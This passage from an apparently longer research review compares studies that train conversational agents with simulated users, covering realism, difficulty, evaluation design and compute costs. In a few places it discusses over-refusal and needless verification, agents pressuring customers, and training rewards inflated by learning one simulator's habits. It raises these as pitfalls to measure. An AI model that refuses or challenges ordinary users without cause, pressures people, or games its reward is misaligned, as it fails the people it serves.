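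No published study seems to have used reinforcement learning to train an agent against a MAP-Elites archive of users. PPol comes closest, but its agents learned by imitating successful conversations. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent whose training included PPol's users completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for one trained only with the ordinary simulator. If the chats were split about evenly, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The drop in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is more suggestive of a real effect.

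### Choosing dimensions and weights

A grid of patience and disclosure has no cell for a customer who confidently gives the wrong order number. Adding dimensions helps, but the number of cells grows quickly. Five dimensions with four levels each make 1,024 cells, and testing one candidate per cell with 20 conversations takes 20,480 conversations, as many as 20 of Qian and colleagues' training steps. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) lets robots learn the dimensions from data instead. PPol worked nearly as well with general-purpose text embeddings as with its 19 hand-picked features, scoring 0.63 against 0.69. But learned dimensions are hard for a developer to interpret, and they may reflect vocabulary more than behavior.

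The trainer should check that simulated users behave as their labels describe, no matter who picks the dimensions. SEAD's 120 starting states are settings given to the role-play model, and TRIP's categories are labels in a prompt. Success rates in TRIP varied widely between categories, so the labels had some effect, but they may not have changed the traits they name. A single measure of variety, such as the entropy that Keizer and colleagues reported, can't distinguish one erratic customer from several consistent ones.

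Measured behaviour also depends on the agent. An agent will rarely ask six questions of a customer who gives all four details at once, so the cell for high patience and full disclosure may stay empty even if the customer would have answered twenty. A fixed script that keeps asking questions would measure patience more fairly.

The trainer then has to decide how often to use each cell. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) gives more tasks to the kinds of user that customer-service departments meet most often. Paglieri and colleagues argue for covering the whole range, since rare users can cause the most serious failures. The choice can change what the agent learns. Suppose one habit succeeds with 90% of ordinary customers and 20% of a rare kind, who make up 5% of the total, while another succeeds with 80% of both. Weighting by frequency favours the first habit, by 86.5% to 80%. Weighting the two kinds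 equally favours the second, by 80% to 55%. With $n$ cells, a trainer can compromise by giving cell $c$ the weight

$$w_c = (1-\lambda)f_c + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $f_c$ is its real frequency and $\lambda$ runs from 0, for real frequencies, to 1, for equal weights.

Equal weights make it more important to keep out impossible customers, because an impossible customer in one cell of a 12-cell grid would take up a twelfth of the training. Recordings of real conversations aren't always enough to identify them. PPol's customer-service reference data contain 495 real conversations, and a kind of customer who accounts for one conversation in 500 has a 37% chance of not appearing there at all. Both measures of invention, backward KL and PPol's second distance, would then count a simulated version of that customer as an error. Someone has to judge whether a customer missing from the recordings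 could exist and whether an agent could help them. A customer returning a jacket for a relative who has the order number is rare but possible. One who gives a different order number every time the agent asks would teach the agent nothing, even though adding them would fill an empty cell and raise coverage.

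## Does this training make agents more robust, and what does it cost?

Coverage, realism and regret all describe the simulated users, but a shop cares whether its agent does better with real customers, including difficult ones, without becoming slower or more suspicious with everyone else. Researchers can test this by comparing two agents that differ only in the users they trained with.

### What a convincing test needs

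Both agents should start as the same model and practise the same tasks, with the same reward and the same amount of compute. If one agent gets a different reward, as happened in *EAU*, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new user simulator. Training is partly random, so each agent also needs several training runs.

The two agents should be tested on users that neither has encountered before. It is better to build these simulated users from a different model than to give the old model new prompts, because an agent can learn how a particular model tends to respond. The test should include easy users as well as difficult ones, and some of them should be human. At success rates near 60%, the test needs about 740 conversations per agent to bring the margin of error on the difference between the two agents down to five percentage points.

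Testing whether it helps for the simulated user to adapt to the individual agent requires a third agent. A trainer can save every version of the simulated user from a co-evolution run, then train a fresh agent against the same versions in the same order. The users get harder on the same schedule but no longer adapt to the agent being trained. If the fresh agent does just as well, the adaptation added nothing, and developers could reuse the saved sequence of users. Psychologists call this a yoked control. SEAD's run with randomly sampled profiles is a similar test, although it also changes the mix of customers.

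### Why the test needs people

Zhou and colleagues measured how far simulators are from people on τ-bench. For each habit, such as writing short messages, they compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's, which gives a similarity score of about 7 out of 100. The researchers combined many such scores with comparisons of the agent's success rates and the ratings users gave it afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

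The simulators also responded to problems differently from people. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, for example by offering an email address instead, while people did so in 8.4%. People were more likely to blame the agent.

Better instructions didn't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini for 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

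Agreement among several simulators is therefore weak evidence about people, since the simulators may share the same faults. As a cheaper alternative to repeating every test with people, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers compare agents broadly in simulation, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people and report whether the ranking holds. Researchers should also ask the participants whether they got what they wanted. In this study, participants judged a third of the conversations that earned a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

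### A realistic user made a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues came closest to this standard in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. All the users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and all stayed frozen while the assistant learned:

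- A basic role-player followed a prompt from the first message on.
- A second role-player began each conversation with a real person's first message.
- A third did the same with a randomly chosen persona, such as someone impatient or someone who types carelessly.
- A fine-tuned user had learned from the human side of about 269,000 real chats.

Two language models scored the training conversations. For the main benchmark, three different models checked each assistant's replies to 1,024 held-out conversations against a list of about 11 requirements. The researchers also paired every assistant with a new simulator, fine-tuned on a separate set of chats, and scored those conversations out of 100.

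| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Score with the new simulator | Score with the basic role-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 51.1% | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 73.0 | 88.5 |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 76.8 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| Recorded chats, no simulator | 61.0% | 80.9 | 87.8 |

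The five trained assistants score within about a point of one another when the basic role-player is the test user, but their scores span almost ten points with the new simulator. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have no reason to prefer any of them.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant had at least five exchanges, saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, and chose the better one each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original model 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time, both clearly above 50%. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original model only 50.6% of the time, which means participants detected no improvement from that training.

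This is good evidence that a more realistic user leads to a better assistant. A repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same ranking on the benchmark, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky training run. But choosing the better of two paragraphs is very different from testing whether an assistant can complete a task such as getting a refund from a shop. Each conversation also continued from the preferred reply, so an assistant often had to continue from the other assistant's reply.

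The training may not have needed a simulator at all. An assistant that practised writing single replies to recorded human conversations met almost as many requirements as the best simulator-trained assistant, though on a benchmark that tests the same task it had practised. Across the five simulators, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues didn't include it in the study with people.

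### A learned user and nine unfamiliar ones

*MIMESIS* (October 2026) makes a similar comparison on longer tasks that involve tools. Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 100 steps, or 51,200 conversations, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with their own frozen 9-billion-parameter simulator. They tested both agents with nine other models as the user, in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents.

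Across the nine test users, the agent's overall score rose from 26.1 with GPT-5.5 as the training user to 29.5 with the learned simulator. The gain varies a great deal between environments, as the averages over the test users show:

| Environment | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauGym (τ-bench customer service) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
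| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| IntentionGym (new) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |
| TelepathyGym (new) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| SearchGym (new) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |

(IntentionGym's scores can exceed 100. The PersuadeGym row leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user there and left every agent with a score of zero.)

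The choice of training user made a difference of only 1.4 points in customer service but nine points in persuasion. The persuasion gap arose because training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse than it was before training. Training with the learned simulator avoided that decline but did not teach the agent to persuade. FunctionGym shows the clearest improvement.

Phan and colleagues also had a language model read the simulated user's private thoughts after each exchange and write coaching notes, which they used as an extra training signal. This raised the overall score to 31.1, though the customer-service average fell from 15.6 to 14.3.

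*MIMESIS* tested its trained agents only with simulated users, but it offers indirect evidence that its simulators are about as difficult as people. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in more than 82% of τ-bench conversations when leading commercial models played the customer. With the trained simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% for people. However, Zhou and colleagues measured exactly 63.6% when people talked to a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reuses that figure, some of the gap between commercial models and people comes from the newer agent, and a simulator that lowers GPT-5.5's success rate to 63.6% may be harder than people.

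In one published example, the simulator was too difficult. The task describes a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both, but the 9-billion-parameter simulator kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer.

### Practice with difficult customers

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues measured how much difficult customers lower agents' performance and whether training with them helps. Their simulated customers ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages such as "Book train, 2". A separate program tracks which details the customer has given and makes sure the customer eventually gives the rest, so an agent can't fail just because it never received the order number.

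They tested five models on 89 MultiWOZ booking tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks, running each task four times. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate successful MultiWOZ conversations, using either cooperative customers only or a mixture that included the difficult ones. The first column of figures shows how much the five models' success fell on average compared with cooperative customers, and the other two show the fine-tuned model's success rates.

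| Customer | Loss before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on cooperative customers | Fine-tuned on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | – | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 12% | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Goes off topic | 29% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Loses patience | 11% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 18% | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The losses depended heavily on the model. On the booking tasks, off-topic customers reduced GPT-4.1-mini's successes by 4% and those of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano by 58%. Customers who combined two kinds of difficult behaviour lowered even GPT-4.1-mini's success rate, from 92.7% to between 76.1% and 86.0%.

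Part of each loss comes from the test's limit of 30 reasoning steps. When an agent ignored an off-topic remark, the customer complained, and dealing with the complaint used up more steps. With impatient customers, every model apologised much more often, which also left fewer steps for the booking.

Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the average from 78.8% to 86.9%. Most of this gain came from customers who asked for unavailable services. The gains with the other types of difficult customer were four to five points each, within or close to the margin of error. The agents doubtless learned something useful about turning down impossible requests. But Shim and colleagues tested them with the same simulator that had produced the training conversations, so part of the gain may come from learning how that simulator makes such requests. They also trained the agents by imitation instead of reinforcement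 learning.

### Realism, variety or difficulty?

The evidence is strongest for realism. Suh and colleagues' second role-player and their fine-tuned user both began with real first messages and had no special persona, so they differed only in how they continued the conversation. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 60% of benchmark comparisons against the one trained with the role-player. Using a larger model for the role-player didn't help significantly, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements met from 60.7% to 64.8%.

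Adding personas to the role-player made less difference. The assistant trained with them won 51% of comparisons against the one trained without them, which is indistinguishable from a tie, though it scored two points higher with the new simulator. Some personas were impatient or vague, so they added difficulty as well as variety.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) isolates a simpler kind of variety, the randomness of one model's word choice, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated user gives nearly the same reply every time. An agent trained with this user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one trained at a temperature of 1.0. But when GPT-4.1 replaced the simulated user, the agent trained at 0.1 performed worse, while the one trained at 1.0 maintained its performance. The higher training reward had come from learning one user's habits.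 TRIP's experiments support the same conclusion for different kinds of user, since agents did better with new customers after training with 40 simulated users than with one.

The evidence that difficulty helps is weaker, especially when the difficulty adapts to the agent. MASP's self-play improved its agent little without a hand-written script, and SEAD's adaptive profiles added 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. Keizer and colleagues' adversarially trained simulator produced no clear gain when people tested the agents.

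The best evidence for joint training comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues. In their bargaining game over books, hats and balls, two agents that had trained together reached a deal 97.4% of the time. When paired with copies of themselves, they reached one only 71.3% of the time, so each had adapted to its partner. But with GLM-5.2, which neither had trained with, they still reached deals 94.8% and 92.9% of the time. An agent trained against a frozen partner reached a deal with that partner 89.7% of the time, but only 59.6% of the time with DeepSeek, which it hadn't trained with. These rates don't measure how good the deals were, and an agent can raise its rate by accepting worse ones.

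By the full standard, Suh and colleagues' experiment is the most convincing, but it tests realism, not co-evolution. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues' work is the most relevant to joint training because they trained an agent with a population of learning simulators and report gains with both real users and held-out simulators. However, they compared the population with a single simulator, so the variety of simulators may explain the gains just as well as their learning. Wang, Cai and colleagues' experiment and *MIMESIS* come next because both tested agents with simulated users run by unfamiliar models. Shim and colleagues' training result ranks lower because they tested the agent with the same simulated user it had trained with.

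### Costs for ordinary customers

An agent that has practised with difficult customers may become worse with easy ones. Let $h$ be the share of difficult customers, and let $g_h$ and $g_e$ be the changes in success with difficult and easy customers. Training raises overall success if

$$h\,g_h + (1-h)\,g_e > 0$$

If training gains an agent ten points with difficult customers and loses it two with easy ones, it raises the agent's average score only when difficult customers make up more than a sixth of the total. A shop where one customer in twenty is difficult would be better off without the training.

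So far, the measured losses are small or absent. Suh and colleagues' best assistant scored as well with the easiest user, the basic role-player, as the assistant trained with that user. In Shim and colleagues' study, success with cooperative customers rose slightly. In joint training, however, Wang, Cai and colleagues' salesperson eventually got worse with a fixed customer, which is a warning sign.

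Success rates miss some drawbacks that customers would notice. Some of Suh and colleagues' participants found the best assistant's replies too long or too literary, especially when they had asked for something short. Suh and colleagues don't report how much extra reading this caused. In a shop, the equivalent would be an agent that needs eight messages to do what used to take five, and a pass-or-fail reward gives both conversations the same score.

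Needless verification is one likely reason for longer conversations. Suppose a simulator often plays customers who get their order number wrong. The agent learns to read every number back. If 5% of real customers make this mistake, the other 95% have to confirm a number that was already right. A developer could measure this by counting how often the agent asks for something it already knows or could look up.

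Suspicion is worse, because it affects honest people. Suppose half the simulated customers in training lie about the delivery date, and the agent learns to challenge 90% of liars and 10% of honest customers. In training, one challenge in ten is unfair. If only 1% of real customers lie, the share of challenges that go to honest customers is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.10}{0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90} \approx 92\%$$

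The agent has the same skill as before, but it now treats about eleven honest people as suspects for every liar it challenges.

Refusals pose the same problem. In self-play safety training, one model tries to obtain harmful help and another learns to withhold it. A defender that refuses everything blocks every attack, so a score for blocked attacks means little without a second score for how the defender handles harmless requests that look suspicious. A shop agent also needs both scores. If the refund limit is 30 days, it should refuse a refund after 40 days and grant one after 29. Shim and colleagues left out the eight τ-bench tasks where the right answer was to transfer the customer to a human, because agents facing difficult customers transferred them far too readily. That was sensible for measuring success, but it means the results don't show whether agents transfer customers when they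 should.

Training agents to persuade also risks teaching them to pressure people, as in MASP's charity conversations. Wang, Cai and colleagues had two annotators judge whether customers had really consented in 200 sales conversations. This guards against a simulator recording consent that the customer never gave, but it wouldn't detect pressure on a customer who agreed after saying no three times. Counting how often the agent asks again after a clear refusal, in both successful and failed conversations, would detect it.

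The table compares the four studies that trained agents and reported the most about the result.

| Study | User in training | Tested with | Gain | Easy customers | Needless checks, refusals and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuned on real chats, frozen | New simulator, 283 people | Preferred 57.3% of the time to the role-play-trained assistant | No loss | Not measured |
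| *MIMESIS* | Trained for realism, frozen | Nine new simulators | Overall score from 26.1 to 29.5 | Not reported separately | Not measured |
| Shim and colleagues | Four difficult behaviours added | The training simulator | Average success from 78.8% to 86.9% | No loss | Repeated tool look-ups only |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Trained with the agent | Unfamiliar models | Sales permission from 84.6% to 89.6% of profiles | Later decline with a fixed customer | Consent only |

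### Computing and people

Suh and colleagues' training runs each took about 600 GPU-hours, or three days on eight A100 GPUs, for roughly 100,000 conversations. Two GPUs trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user, and four ran the language models that judged the conversations. Using a program that checks a database instead would remove most of the computation spent on judging, but a simulated user that needs its own judge for realism or rationality would require that computation again.

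Building a realistic user simulator takes extra compute, but only once. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter simulator took 120 GPU-hours, a fifth as many as one training run. Phan and colleagues used about 3,700 GPU-hours (32 A100s for almost five days) on the first stage of training their 9-billion-parameter simulator, before any reinforcement learning.

Joint training repeats this work for each new agent, because the simulator has to learn again alongside it. Training the simulator also takes more memory than running it. Running a 14-billion-parameter simulator takes about 28 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Training all its weights with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 224 gigabytes. Suh and colleagues ran their simulator on two processors, which can't hold that much.

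Testing with people is much cheaper than training. Suh and colleagues paid participants $10 each, or $2,830 in total before platform fees. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, their 16 training runs would have cost about $19,000, nearly seven times as much.
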